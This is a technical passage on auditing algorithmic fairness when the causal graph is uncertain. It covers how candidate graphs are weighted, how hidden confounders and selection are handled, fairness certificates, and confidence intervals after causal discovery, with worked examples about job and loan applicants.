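CF-GU gives every listed graph the same weight. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGuard*, instead weight graphs by how well they fit the data. Li, Sinnott and colleagues, whose work on mortgage applicants came up earlier, list CausalGuard as a fairness method, but it estimates the effect of a treatment, such as a training programme, on an outcome. An auditor could adapt it by treating the sensitive attribute as the treatment and the score as the outcome. It works as follows:

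1. Ask a language model, for each pair of variables, how likely it is that one directly causes the other.
2. Draw candidate graphs at random using these probabilities, and remove arrows that independence tests do not support.
3. Give each graph a weight that depends on its BIC score and on the language model's probabilities. Then find an adjustment set for each graph, and add up the weights of graphs that share one.
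4. For each adjustment set, calculate a "pseudo-outcome" for each person, which is a noisy estimate of the treatment's effect on that person. Average these using the weights.
5. Use separate calibration records to turn the result into an interval.

The last step, conformal inference, starts with rough intervals and measures how far each calibration record's pseudo-outcome lies outside its interval, counting distances inside as negative. If a new record comes from the same population, its distance is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration distances. Widening the intervals by roughly the 90th percentile of these distances therefore ensures that they contain at least 90% of new pseudo-outcomes on average.

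This guarantee holds for any sample size and does not require a correct graph, because it covers the weighted pseudo-outcome, which the method itself defines, rather than the true effect. On a protein-signalling dataset, the method found only two of the 17 true arrows and added 20 false ones, yet its intervals contained the weighted pseudo-outcome 95.7% of the time.

For applicants with a back injury, the effect of the injury on the score was −10, −6 or −4, depending on which of three graphs was true. Weighting the graphs equally gives an average of −6.7, which is not the effect under any of them. An interval that covers pseudo-outcomes scattered around −6.7 may contain the true effect, but only because noise in the individual estimates makes the interval wide.

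Singh and colleagues prove that the average of the pseudo-outcomes approaches the true effect as the data grow, but only under much stronger assumptions. There must be no hidden common causes, and every kind of person must have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. The regressions must be accurate, and the list must contain adjustment sets that give the right effect for each kind of person. The BIC scores must also increasingly favour the graphs with those adjustment sets over all others.

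The list of candidate graphs is often too short for the audit to be safe to rely on. Singh and colleagues warn that with at least 20 variables and 30 arrows, even a set of 100 random graphs may be unlikely to include the true one, and their main experiments used five. A wrong graph can still give a valid adjustment set, but there is no guarantee that any graph on the list does.

On two benchmarks with known effects, the intervals contained the true effect 99.9% and 97.1% of the time, against a target of 90%. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of graph uncertainty. On the infant health benchmark, using one graph instead of 20, or reversing the language model's probabilities, made almost no difference.

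One reason may be that the method assumes by default that all other variables come before the treatment. This is often reasonable for a training programme but wrong for sex, which comes before the other variables. For a back injury, the auditor doesn't know whether heavy work comes before or after it.

### Why the data cannot set the weights within a class

By Bayes' rule, the relative weight of two graphs after seeing the data is

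P(G₁ | data) / P(G₂ | data) = [P(G₁) / P(G₂)] × [P(data | G₁) / P(data | G₂)]

The first factor on the right is the prior, the graphs' relative weight before seeing any data. The second compares how well the graphs fit the data. Meek noted that the usual scores are identical for equivalent graphs, so the second factor is exactly 1 for two graphs in the same equivalence class.

Reversing an arrow between two variables that have the same other parents gives another factorisation of the same distribution, as with the chains and the fork earlier. A series of such reversals can turn any graph in an equivalence class into any other. *Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) uses this argument to prove that equivalent graphs have the same likelihood for every dataset under a standard Bayesian score. *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* (2013) proves that several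 other common scores, including BIC, are also equal for equivalent graphs.

The weights within a class therefore come entirely from the prior, and they can largely determine the result. For the applicants with a back injury, different weights on the three graphs give these average effects:

| Weights | Average effect |
|---|---|
| One third each | −6.7 |
| 80% on "injury affects heavy work and exercise", 10% on each of the others | −9.0 |
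| 80% on "exercise affects injury, injury affects heavy work", 10% on each of the others | −4.8 |

A company that wants to look fair could choose the last row, and no amount of applicant data would show that the choice was wrong. Equal weights are no more neutral, since in the simulation by Valério and colleagues they amount to assuming a one-in-three chance that A comes first in the chain.

Singh and colleagues prove that the data eventually outweigh the language model's output, assuming that BIC separates the valid graphs from the rest. They acknowledge that BIC may not distinguish equivalent graphs. If equivalent graphs require different adjustment sets, as they do for the injured applicants, the assumption fails and the language model's output still determines the result.

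A score can distinguish between equivalent graphs if it assumes more about the equations. For example, Singh and colleagues suggest logistic equations for yes-or-no variables, which can give two equivalent graphs different scores. The weights then depend on whether the assumed form of the equations is right.

Bayesian weighting is still reasonable for comparing graphs from different classes, which differ in how well they fit.

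### Testing weights on advice to rejected applicants

A fairness audit is hard to check because nobody observes what would have happened to the same person had their sex been different. Recourse, or advice on how to reverse a refusal, is easier to test in simulations, where the researcher knows the true model and can see whether following the advice would change the decision.

Li, Sinnott and colleagues simulated chains of 20 variables, which have 20 candidate graphs, each with a different starting variable. They fitted flexible equations to each graph from 128 records and looked for the cheapest advice for 1,000 rejected applicants. The table compares three rules for accepting a piece of advice:

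| The advice must work under | Applicants who got advice | Advice that worked | Advice that passed a recheck under all 20 graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One graph chosen at random | 433 | 181 | 55 |
| Graphs with at least 80% of the weight | 436 | 184 | 53 |
| All 20 graphs | 341 | 251 | 229 |

With the 80% rule and equal weights, all 436 recommendations passed the method's own check, but only 184 worked. The check used fresh samples and again required success under graphs with at least 80% of the total weight. The rule did about as well as picking one graph at random.

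The set-up explains most of this. Applicants could change only the variables at the two ends of the chain. In 18 of the 20 graphs, the chain starts somewhere in the middle, so both ends are pure effects, and changing them alters nothing else. In the true graph, the chain starts at one end, and changing that variable can alter all the others, sometimes for the worse. The 18 graphs have 90% of the weight, so they can satisfy the 80% rule without the true graph. The recheck is also easy to pass under these 18 graphs, because changing a pure effect leaves no uncertainty about the other variables.

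Eighteen graphs that give the same answer are therefore not 18 separate pieces of evidence for it. If the chain had 100 variables, 98 graphs would agree, and the true graph would have only 1% of the weight. An organisation could reduce the true graph's weight by recording more variables.

The exact figure of 184 is unreliable because the 1,000 applicants came from only ten simulated datasets. The success rate under the 80% rule averaged 43% across the datasets, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so nearly all of the advice worked in some datasets and nearly none in others. But the reason for the failures does not depend on the sample size.

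Li, Sinnott and colleagues also varied the weights, using 500 applicants and letting them change variables in the middle of the chain. Advice again had to work under at least 80% of the weight:

| Weights | Applicants who got advice | Advice that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 205 | 162 |
| 80% on the true graph | 236 | 236 |
| 80% on a wrong, optimistic graph | 258 | 38 |

The last row uses a wrong graph chosen deliberately to exaggerate the benefits of easy actions, so it shows what can go wrong rather than what usually happens. Still, anyone judging the weights by how many applicants got advice would have preferred the worst ones.

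### Averages, thresholds and worst cases

When Li, Sinnott and colleagues gave the method the true equations, the only remaining uncertainty was about the graph. They then compared the worst case and the 80% threshold with a third rule, which accepts advice if the applicant's average score across the graphs is high enough. Each cell gives the share of applicants who got advice, followed by the share of that advice that worked:

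| Variables | Worst case | 80% threshold | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92%, 100% | 94%, 84% | 99%, 4% |
| 5 | 83%, 100% | 89%, 46% | 94%, 32% |
| 10 | 56%, 100% | 62%, 37% | 66%, 32% |
| 20 | 36%, 100% | 45%, 32% | 45%, 33% |

The worst-case rule is guaranteed to succeed because the true graph is on the list and its equations are correct. With fitted equations, its success rate for 20 variables was 74% (251 of 341). The average does worst with three variables, where a high score under some graphs can offset a refusal under the true one.

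Russell and colleagues raise a similar objection to Bayesian averaging in fairness. If a designer builds a fair predictor for each causal model and averages the predictors, the result may be unfair to a particular person under any or even all of the models. They add that regulators may require a limit on the worst case.

Averaging the measured unfairness also lets effects in opposite directions cancel. If the construction company gives injured applicants a bonus of 6.7 points, the effect of the injury is −3.3, +0.7 or +2.7, depending on the graph, and the average is about zero. If the auditor tolerates 3 points, the score also passes a 60% threshold, because two of the three graphs are within the limit. The score fails only the worst-case rule, because injured applicants lose 3.3 points under one graph.

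The worst case has its own cost, because a single candidate graph can block everything. In an example that Li, Sinnott and colleagues built to show this, they added candidate graphs one at a time and counted how many of 100 applicants could get advice that worked under all of them:

| Candidate graphs | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who got advice | 100 | 95 | 66 | 38 | 9 | 0 |

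The clearest evidence for relaxing the worst-case rule comes from a loan simulation in which the rule gave advice to only 19 of 1,000 applicants, and the advice worked for 17. A 50% threshold gave advice to 202 applicants, and it worked for 186. With all 20 graphs on the list, an 80% threshold would have helped 95 applicants, and the advice would have worked under the true graph.

But half of the eight candidate graphs in that simulation were outside the true equivalence class. They reversed an arrow between income and savings whose direction could have been determined with enough data. When the list contained only the four equivalent graphs, the worst-case rule produced advice for 200 applicants, and the advice worked for 186. The 50% threshold produced advice for 225, and it worked for 191. So most of the harm came from the four graphs outside the class, and removing them helped almost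 as much as relaxing the rule.

This suggests using weights only where the data can inform them. An auditor can take the worst case within each equivalence class and use resampling or Bayesian weights to compare the classes. In the CF-GU simulation, every resample gave a CPDAG with at least one member in which A comes first. Even without background knowledge, the worst-case switch rate would therefore have been about 0.5 or higher in nearly all resamples, compared with the reported average of 0.210.

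Such a result may be too harsh, so the auditor should also report what it depends on. Li, Sinnott and colleagues recommend stating how much weight supports a piece of advice and under which graphs it fails. For the simulated classifier, the auditor could report that about 60% of the rejected people with A = 0 would have been accepted with A = 1 if A influences X₁, and almost none if X₁ influences A. If A is sex, the auditor can rule out the second possibility. If A is a back injury and X₁ is heavy work, the company could ask applicants when the injury happened.

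## Hidden common causes and selected samples

Taking the worst case over an equivalence class protects people only if the true graph is in the class. PC, GES and BOSS assume that no unrecorded variable affects two of the recorded ones, and that the variables do not affect who ends up in the data. If either assumption is false, every graph in the CPDAG they return can be wrong, even with unlimited data.

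### How the true graph drops out

Suppose a lender does not ask for race, so an auditor estimates it from applicants' surnames and addresses. Half of the applicants live in a poor neighbourhood and half in a rich one. The auditor records 80% of applicants in the poor neighbourhood as black and 20% of those in the rich one. Credit scores average 620 in the poor neighbourhood and 700 in the rich one, and within each neighbourhood they do not depend on recorded race. Overall, applicants recorded as black average 636 and the others average 684.

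If the file has no column for neighbourhood, PC will join recorded race and credit score with an undirected edge, even though neither affects the other. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) illustrates this error with a graph of this kind. The equivalence class contains two graphs, one for each direction of the edge. Adding the rule that nothing causes race leaves only the graph in which race affects credit score. That graph gives an estimated effect of 48 points, when the true effect of recorded race is zero.

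Selection can create a false edge too. Suppose that 10% of black people and 10% of white people carry a weapon. The police stop half of the people who carry one, and they stop 20% of the black people and 5% of the white people who don't. In a database of the people they stopped, 22% of the black people and 53% of the white people had a weapon. Being stopped is a collider, and it has the same value in every record. PC will again draw an edge, and an auditor who applies the rule that nothing causes race will conclude that being black lowers the chance of carrying a weapon by 31 percentage points.

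### What FCI can still determine

FCI, the variant of PC that allows for hidden common causes, returns a partial ancestral graph (PAG). Like a CPDAG, a PAG represents all graphs with the same independences, but these graphs may include unrecorded variables. Each end of an edge has one of three marks. A tail means the variable at that end causes the other, directly or indirectly. An arrowhead means it does not. A circle means the data are consistent with either.

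X ↔ Y means that X and Y share a hidden cause, and X ○→ Y means that either X causes Y or they only share a hidden cause. *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders* (2022) points out that even with X → Y, the two may also share a hidden cause. An edge with two tails indicates selection. According to *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025), it means that both variables affect who is in the data.

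In the lending and police examples, FCI would return only a circle at each end. This is correct but tells the auditor nothing about the cause. It does better with the construction company's five variables, if we set selection aside:

| Pair | CPDAG | PAG |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and education | sex → education | sex ○→ education |
| Distance and education | distance → education | distance ○→ education |
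| Education and strength | education → strength | education → strength |
| Sex and strength | sex → strength | sex → strength |
| Distance and housing cost | undirected | distance ○–○ housing cost |

The company can still conclude that education builds strength, and it can rule out a hidden cause of both, such as farm work. If farm work affected both, distance and farm work would be dependent among applicants with the same sex and education, so distance and strength would be dependent too. But distance and strength are independent among these applicants. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) notes that some patterns of independence rule out hidden confounding, while others suggest it.

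Education, however, is now only a possible descendant of sex. Knowing that education cannot change the sex recorded at birth no longer helps, because the arrowhead at education in the PAG already rules that out, and a hidden common cause could still explain the edge. To make education a definite descendant, the company has to assume that sex and education share no hidden cause, which is a stronger assumption than the rule that no recorded variable causes sex.

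FCI may find few fully directed paths in real data. When Zanna and colleagues ran it on the Adult dataset, only marital status, among race, sex, age and marital status, had a fully directed path to salary.

An auditor can sometimes calculate an effect even when a mark is undetermined. *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) describes algorithms that find a formula for an interventional effect whenever the PAG determines one, and another algorithm that bounds the effect when it does not.

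### Fairness methods that allow for hidden causes

Most fairness methods for uncertain graphs do not use PAGs. Zuo and colleagues (2022) assume no hidden confounders and no selection, and leave fairness on PAGs to future work, which they expect to be much harder. Their 2024 method makes the same assumptions. Su and colleagues' 2026 method still works on CPDAGs. Valério and colleagues acknowledge that real data often violate the assumptions behind BOSS, but resampling cannot reveal the problem because every resample is missing the same variables and people.

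Running FCI is not enough if later steps ignore its edge marks. In the heart-failure audit by Nagesh and colleagues, PC and FCI gave the same adjacency matrices because the comparison left out FCI's information about possible hidden confounders.

The main exception is the method of Rho and colleagues, which starts from FCI and keeps hidden causes in the model. In a simulation with 50,000 records and no hidden common causes, FCI and background knowledge could not rule out such causes. The intervals for the direct, indirect and non-causal effects accounted for this possibility and still contained the true values.

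They also split the gaps in COMPAS risk scores into three parts. The table shows how much each part adds to the difference in the chance of a high score:

| Group | Raw gap | Direct | Through charge and prior offences | Non-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 0.254 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 to 0.277 |
| Over 30 | −0.202 | −0.451 to −0.033 | −0.111 to −0.035 | −0.261 to 0.316 |
| Male | 0.063 | 0 | −0.020 to 0.166 | −0.128 to 0.152 |

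Allowing for hidden causes makes the intervals for age and sex too wide to be very informative. The non-causal part of the age gap, for example, could be anywhere from −26 to +32 percentage points.

Rho and colleagues allowed two-headed edges wherever possible, and their final graph has no causal path from race to the score. The interval for race is narrow because, without such a path, the non-causal part must equal the raw gap. The score is therefore counterfactually fair with respect to race. An auditor who assumed that race has no causes, hidden or recorded, would attribute the whole 25-point gap to race. Rho and colleagues argue that the non-causal part should still count as unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's output.

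Yang, Ejaz and colleagues have built neural causal models that are consistent with a PAG and can represent counterfactual distributions. These models could be useful for fairness, but they are general-purpose, so an auditor would still have to adapt them.

### Varying the strength of a hidden cause

An auditor who cannot rule out a hidden cause can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong it would have to be to change the verdict. Suppose that applicants with a back injury score 10 points lower on average, and that age is not on file. If injured applicants are eight years older on average and each year of age lowers the score by half a point, age accounts for 4 of the 10 points. To account for all 10, each year would have to lower the score by 1.25 points. Someone who knows the job can then judge whether an effect that large is plausible.

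Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, applied this idea to the law school data. Their assumed graph has arrows from race to college grades and to the admission test, and from grades to the test. The analysis has four steps:

1. Fit the equations with independent noise, and train a counterfactually fair predictor on the noise terms.
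2. Fix a correlation p between the noise terms of grades and test scores, which stands for a hidden common cause, and refit the equations.
3. Use the refitted equations to calculate each student's grades and test score with a different race.
4. Give the predictor the actual and the counterfactual student. The average squared difference between its two predictions is the counterfactual unfairness.

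Unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, stayed fairly flat between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first rise and that numerical instability caused the second. Negative correlations did less harm than positive ones.

They repeated the analysis on a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, predicting health from race and three measures of satisfaction. With three noise terms, some combinations of correlations are impossible, so the worst case may not put every correlation at the limit. For example, if two noise terms are independent, a third cannot have a correlation above 0.71 with both. They therefore used optimisation to search for the worst combination, and the curve had a similar shape.

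In both datasets, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of a model that used all the features and a model that left out only race. But Kilbertus and colleagues measured the unfairness of those two models differently, by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's. A model's predictions can differ from the fair predictor's because they are more accurate, so this comparison is weak evidence that the fair predictor is robust.

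The experiments also vary the less dangerous kind of confounding, which comes from hidden causes shared only by variables other than A. In linear models, these causes do not change the counterfactuals, so without regularisation the measured unfairness would be exactly zero for every p. The experiments leave out the hidden causes that matter most, which are those that A shares with a feature, like age in the back injury example.

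A direct effect can sometimes be detected whatever the strength of the hidden cause. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* considers hidden causes of department choice and admission, and asks whether applicants to the same department would have had the same chance if their sex had been different. Fairness in this sense implies, for each department d,

P(applies to d and gets in | one sex) + P(applies to d and is rejected | other sex) ≤ 1

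To see why, suppose that sex has no direct effect. The department would then admit some people and reject the rest, whatever their sex. The first term cannot exceed the share it would admit, and the second cannot exceed the share it would reject. Those shares add up to 1, so the sum of the two terms cannot exceed 1. If 90% of each sex apply to a department that admits 60% of its male applicants and 30% of its female applicants, the sum is 0.54 + 0.63 = 1.17, so the department discriminates. But if fewer than half of the men and fewer than half of the women apply, the sum is always below 1, and the test cannot detect any discrimination.

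### Selection and the wrong counterfactual

Selection can also make counterfactuals wrong when the attribute is random at birth. Suppose that half of all women have a strength of 40 and half have 60, and that each would have been 20 points stronger as a man. Half of all men therefore have a strength of 60 and half have 80. All the men apply to the construction company, along with only the stronger women. Among applicants, women average 60 and men average 70. A model in which sex has no causes will therefore predict that these women would have averaged 70 as men, but they would all have had a strength of 80.

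Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, trace the error to an assumption called ignorability, which says that X(a), the features people would have with A = a, is independent of A. This follows if A has no causes, shares none with the features, and all noise terms are independent. Researchers normally use a randomised trial to ensure it. In the law school data, ignorability would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, their features would have had the same distribution as those of the women who applied. Fawkes and colleagues question whether this is plausible for the 1950s, when many of those men would not have gone to college if they had been women.

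They accept ignorability for birth sex in the whole population, at least as an approximation, and ask when it survives selection. Let I = 1 mean that a person is in the data, and I(a) = 1 that the person would be in the data with A = a. Ignorability survives if and only if

P(I(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(I = 1 | A = a) = P(I(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(I = 1 | A = a′)

For the stronger women in the example, the left side is 1/0.5 = 2 and the right side is 1/1 = 1, so ignorability fails.

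This condition lets us test ignorability on the Adult data. Women make up 33% of the data but 51% of the US population, so a woman is 0.475 times as likely as a man to be included. The condition requires each woman's chance of inclusion to be 0.475 times what it would have been if she were a man, so it cannot exceed 0.475. But the compilers kept everyone in the census records who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours. Women who met the rules were certain to be included, so ignorability fails.

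The limits are 0.421 for the German credit data and 0.789 for the law school data. Fawkes and colleagues do not identify women in either dataset whose chance exceeds the limit. Their case rests on faithfulness, because if sex and grades both affect who applies to law school, ignorability could hold only through an exact cancellation. This is a convincing argument against exact ignorability, but an auditor cannot use it to determine how large the error is.

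When ignorability fails, a predictor that is counterfactually fair under the fitted model is guaranteed only to satisfy demographic parity among the people in the data. A predictor that is truly counterfactually fair may violate demographic parity. For example, if the company scored applicants by the strength they would have had as men, every woman would get 80 and men would average 70. An auditor would be wrong to take this gap as proof of unfairness.

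### How much a few missing people can matter

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, measured how much such problems can change a fairness score. They looked for three problems in standard fairness datasets: a label that is a proxy for the real outcome, selection, and policies that change the outcome, such as a bank's interest rates affecting who repays. They found selection in 85% of the datasets and all three problems in 61%.

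They then trained 18 classifiers on each of 14 datasets and calculated the worst value of each measure for a given amount of error. Having 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing was enough to raise the upper bound to its maximum for a classifier trained on Adult to have equal error rates for both groups. Demographic parity was the most robust measure.

Error rates can depend on small groups. If women with high incomes make up 4% of the records and 5% of all labels are wrong, every label for these women could be wrong. The bounds give the worst case that the data don't rule out, so they don't show how large the error usually is.

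Causal measures appeared less fragile in this experiment, but it assumed that the rate of counterfactual unfairness among people in the data was known exactly. The 2022 paper shows that selection undermines the calculation of that rate, so the causal measures are more fragile than the experiment suggests. Under the experiment's assumption, the range for counterfactual unfairness grew in proportion to the share of people missing. For example, if a decision would switch for 10% of the people in the data and 5% of the population is missing, the true rate is between 0.95 × 10% = 9.5% and 9.5% + 5% = 14.5%.

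### Does anything cause sex or race?

The assumption that sex has no causes is well supported if the attribute is birth sex and the data cover a whole population, because birth sex is close to random and nothing that happens later can change it. But fairness methods need the assumption to hold among the people in an employer's or a court's records, which rarely cover a whole population.

The case is much weaker for race. A child's race is associated with the parents' education, their income and the neighbourhood of birth, all of which affect later outcomes. Fawkes and colleagues (2022) therefore do not assume ignorability for race. Adding the parents' race to the graph only moves the problem back a generation. Rho and colleagues go further and draw an arrow from birthplace to race in their example.

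One reply is that race is a social category, and that inherited disadvantage is part of what it means to belong to a race. The whole gap could then count as an effect of race. But a counterfactual requires changing someone's race while keeping their background, and on this view it is unclear what that would mean. The reply supports measuring the gap more than it supports interpreting it causally.

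The assumption can fail because of how an organisation records the attribute, even when the attribute itself has no causes. In the lending example, the address affected recorded race. The same can happen if an official guesses a person's race, or if people disclose a disability only when they expect to benefit.

An auditor can look for two warning signs. One is a link between the attribute and something it cannot affect, such as the one between race and age in COMPAS. The other is a difference between a group's share of the data and its share of the population, although this is harmless if selection depends only on the attribute. Finding neither sign does not prove that the assumption holds.

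The failures do not affect every conclusion equally:

| Claim | If A shares a hidden cause with a feature | If A and the features affect selection |
|---|---|---|
| The raw gap is the total effect of A | fails | fails |
| A counterfactually fair score has the same distribution in both groups | fails | fails |
| Path-specific effects can be computed without equations | may fail | may fail |
| A score built on true non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair | holds | holds |
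| Features independent of A in the data are not its descendants | holds, given faithfulness | holds, given faithfulness |
| The company can read the direct effect of A off its own formula | holds | holds |

Dropping every feature that depends on A is therefore safer than correcting for A's estimated effect, though it may discard harmless features. But it relies on faithfulness, which is harder to defend when the sample is selected. Suppose the company has records only of its current workers, the job requires a strength of 60, and men with a strength of 80 find better-paid work elsewhere. Every recorded worker then has a strength of 60, so strength is independent of sex in the records and would be kept, even though each of the women would have been 20 points stronger as a man.

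## What a fairness certificate would have to prove

A company that wants to prove that its model is fair has to state how unfair the model could be and how sure it is of that. A fairness certificate does both. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's unfairness under the true causal graph is at most ε:

P(U(G*) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here G* is the true graph, and U(G) is the model's unfairness if G is true. The company chooses δ in advance, for example 5%, and calculates ε from its data. The probability is over random draws of that data. If many companies followed the same procedure with δ = 5%, at most about 5% would report an ε below their model's true unfairness.

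### A recipe

Three steps are enough to produce a certificate:

1. Use the data to build a set of graphs that contains G* with probability at least 1 − δ/2.
2. For each graph G in the set, calculate an upper limit on unfairness that would hold with probability at least 1 − δ/2 if G were true.
3. Report the largest of these limits as ε.

The certificate can be wrong only if the set doesn't contain G* or the limit for G* is too low. Each has a probability of at most δ/2, so the probability that either happens is at most δ. This is true even if both steps use the same records, because adding the two probabilities doesn't require the errors to be independent.

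There is no need to divide δ/2 by the number of graphs, as a multiple-testing correction would, because only the limit for the true graph, G*, has to be right. If the limit for another graph is too low, the largest limit is still at least as high as the one for G*. With a million graphs and δ = 5%, the correction would put each limit 5.45 standard errors above its estimate instead of 1.96, for no benefit.

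Trying more models raises the chance that an unfair one passes by luck. If a company tries 20 models that are all too unfair, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The limits in the second step should also come from records that the company did not use for training, because a model trained with a fairness penalty will look fairer on its training records than it is.

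Suppose that the construction company has records of 500 applicants, half of them women, and treats strength as admissible. It assumes that nothing causes sex, that there are no hidden common causes or selection, and that the equations are linear. Either education comes before strength or strength comes before education. A graph with extra arrows still gives the right effects, so the company needs only two graphs, one for each order, with every possible arrow. One of them must be adequate, so the company can spend the whole 5% on the second step. If the estimates happen to equal their expected values, it gets:

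| Order | Effect of being a woman, strength held fixed | Standard error | Upper limit on its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education first | −8 | 0.45 | 8.7 |
| Strength first | +6 | 0.37 | 6.6 |

The company can certify that the unfairness is at most 8.7 points. It would not need a graph to certify the total effect of sex on the score, because that effect is the raw gap of 22 points, with an upper limit of 23.4.

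### Why ε can be too large to use

Suppose the company replaces the 3-point penalty for women with a 5-point bonus. If education comes first, the bonus offsets the points women lose from having less education, and the unfairness is zero. If strength comes first, women have 1.8 more years of education than equally strong men, so they score 14 points higher. The company has to report an ε of more than 14, even though the formula may be perfectly fair.

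With unlimited records, also recording distance and housing cost would settle the order, because the five variables together show that education builds strength. But if the certificate has to be valid at a fixed sample size for effects of any size, the company still can't discard the other order. A complete graph, which has an edge between every pair of variables, implies no independences, so it fits any data. Its arrows can also be arbitrarily weak or nearly cancel, so it can produce practically the same data as the true, sparser graph. A set of graphs that reliably contains the complete graph when that graph is true must therefore contain it almost as often when the sparser graph is true.

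All complete graphs on the same variables are Markov equivalent, so the set includes one for every causal order. If sex comes first, there are 24 orders for five variables and 362,880 for ten. The company's ε would still be close to 14 if distance had only a modest effect on education. The near-cancellations that cause this also prevent causal discovery from being uniformly consistent.

The easiest solution is to start from a causal order that everyone accepts. The company can then draw every arrow the order allows and use that one graph. It could also assume that no effect is smaller than some fixed size, but simulations by Uhler and colleagues suggest that this assumption is often false. Most published methods instead restrict the equations or offer a guarantee that holds only as the sample grows without limit.

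### Ordinary intervals in a learned graph

A common shortcut is to learn one graph and calculate ordinary confidence intervals from it. Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues (2022), in *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery*, explain why using the same data for both steps makes the intervals invalid. Suppose an analyst draws an edge between two variables only if their estimated association is significant at the 5% level. If the variables are unrelated, the true association is zero, but every 95% interval the analyst reports for such an edge will exclude zero.

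To measure the problem, Gradu and colleagues generated unrelated variables, ran GES, and calculated a 95% interval for a randomly chosen edge in the resulting graph. With ten variables, the intervals were wrong more than 5% of the time even with 10,000 records. A fairness auditor should worry even more about the edges that GES leaves out, because the analyst then reports an effect of exactly zero, with no interval.

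Gradu and colleagues describe three remedies. One can learn the graph from some of the records and estimate the effect from the rest, or divide the error probability by the number of candidate graphs. Their own method adds random noise to the graphs' scores before choosing the best one, which limits how much the chosen graph can reveal about the sample. The analyst then calculates ordinary intervals at a stricter error level:

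α̃ = (α − γ) exp(−nη²/2 − η√(n ln(2/γ)/2))

Here α is the error probability the analyst wants, n is the number of records, γ is a small part of α, and a smaller η means more noise. With α = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and η = 1/√n, the stricter level is about 0.5%, which makes the intervals 44% wider. The formula does not depend on the number of graphs. In the paper's experiments, the noisy method found better graphs than splitting the data when there were many variables relative to the number of records.

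None of these remedies produces a fairness certificate, because they all concern the effect in the selected graph. If that graph lacks the arrow from sex to education, the interval is valid for an effect of −13, while the true total effect is −22. Gradu and colleagues defend targeting the effect in the selected graph by arguing that every causal graph is only an approximation. That is reasonable for exploring a dataset, but a valid interval around −13 doesn't help an applicant who lost 22 points.

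### Intervals for the true effect

*Confidence in Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty in Linear Causal Models* (Strieder and Drton, 2023) constructs a confidence set for the true effect. For every possible effect size, the method tests whether some causal order could have produced both the data and an effect of that size. It rejects a size only if that size fails under every order, and the remaining sizes form the confidence set. The set can exclude the true size only if the test rejects it under the true order, which happens with probability at most α in large samples, so the method needs no correction for the number of orders. Testing orders instead of graphs also greatly reduces computation, since 12 variables have more than 10²⁶ possible graphs but only 479 million orders.

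The method assumes linear equations and normal noise with the same variance for every variable, which makes the true order identifiable. Equal variances are hard to defend when variables have different units. For the company, the noise has a standard deviation of one year for education and 2 points for strength, so the assumption fails if the company records education in years but holds if it uses half-years. Without equal variances, several graphs may fit the data equally well. *Identifying Total Causal Effects in Linear Models under Partial Homoscedasticity* (2024) gives a confidence set for that case too, and shows that equal variances for just the cause and the outcome can be enough to resolve the ambiguity.

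Strieder and Drton also explain that resampling the data is not a safe alternative, because a small change in the data can switch the learned graph and make the estimated effect jump. The usual theory behind resampling does not allow for such jumps, and in their simulations resampling failed to capture the uncertainty correctly. The intervals that Valério and colleagues calculate from resampled graphs therefore have no guaranteed coverage, even if all their assumptions about the data hold.

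A second version of Strieder and Drton's method is valid at any sample size. It fits a model to one part of the data, then compares that model's fit on the other part with the best fit the proposed effect size allows there. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) warns that this guarantee may not extend to software that only approximates the best fit. If the software misses the best fit, the method can reject the true effect size.

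*Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings* (Wang, Kolar and Drton, 2023) assumes additive noise instead of equal variances. Its method keeps every causal order in which the errors look independent of the supposed causes. On daily stock returns for 12 industries, it kept more than 10,000 orders, about one in 45,000 of those possible. A single estimated order put manufacturing before chemicals, which implies that chemicals have no effect on manufacturing. The 90% confidence set for that effect contained zero, but also every value from 0.268 to 0.413 and from 0.980 to 1.093.

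If the equations are linear and the noise is normal, the method can't reject any wrong order. Wang and colleagues point out that the confidence set is then uninformative but still valid. False assumptions are more dangerous. In the earlier threshold example, where training raises strength only after a man has done enough of it, an additive-noise model fits perfectly in the wrong direction. With enough records, the method would reject the true order and keep the false one. The error would go unnoticed because only an empty set would reveal that the model is wrong.

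### Perturbing the independence tests

The method closest to the three-step recipe is by Chang, Guo and Malinsky (2024), in *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery*. They work as follows:

1. Run PC many times, each time adding random noise to the result of every independence test.
2. Discard runs whose arrows contradict each other or form a cycle.
3. For every member of every remaining CPDAG, calculate an interval for the effect.
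4. Report the union of all the intervals.

The method splits the error probability between the graph and the estimate, as in the recipe. With enough runs, at least one is likely to have test results close to the true values, and that run returns the right CPDAG. The union then covers the true effect with the stated probability as the numbers of records and runs grow. This guarantee requires faithfulness and no hidden common causes, but no minimum effect size.

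In simulations with ten variables, each with seven neighbours on average, ordinary 95% intervals in a graph learned by PC contained the true effect less than 65% of the time. The new intervals reached 95% with suitable settings. However, Chang and colleagues drew the arrow strengths between 0.5 and 1 in absolute value before rescaling them, so the test included few very weak arrows.

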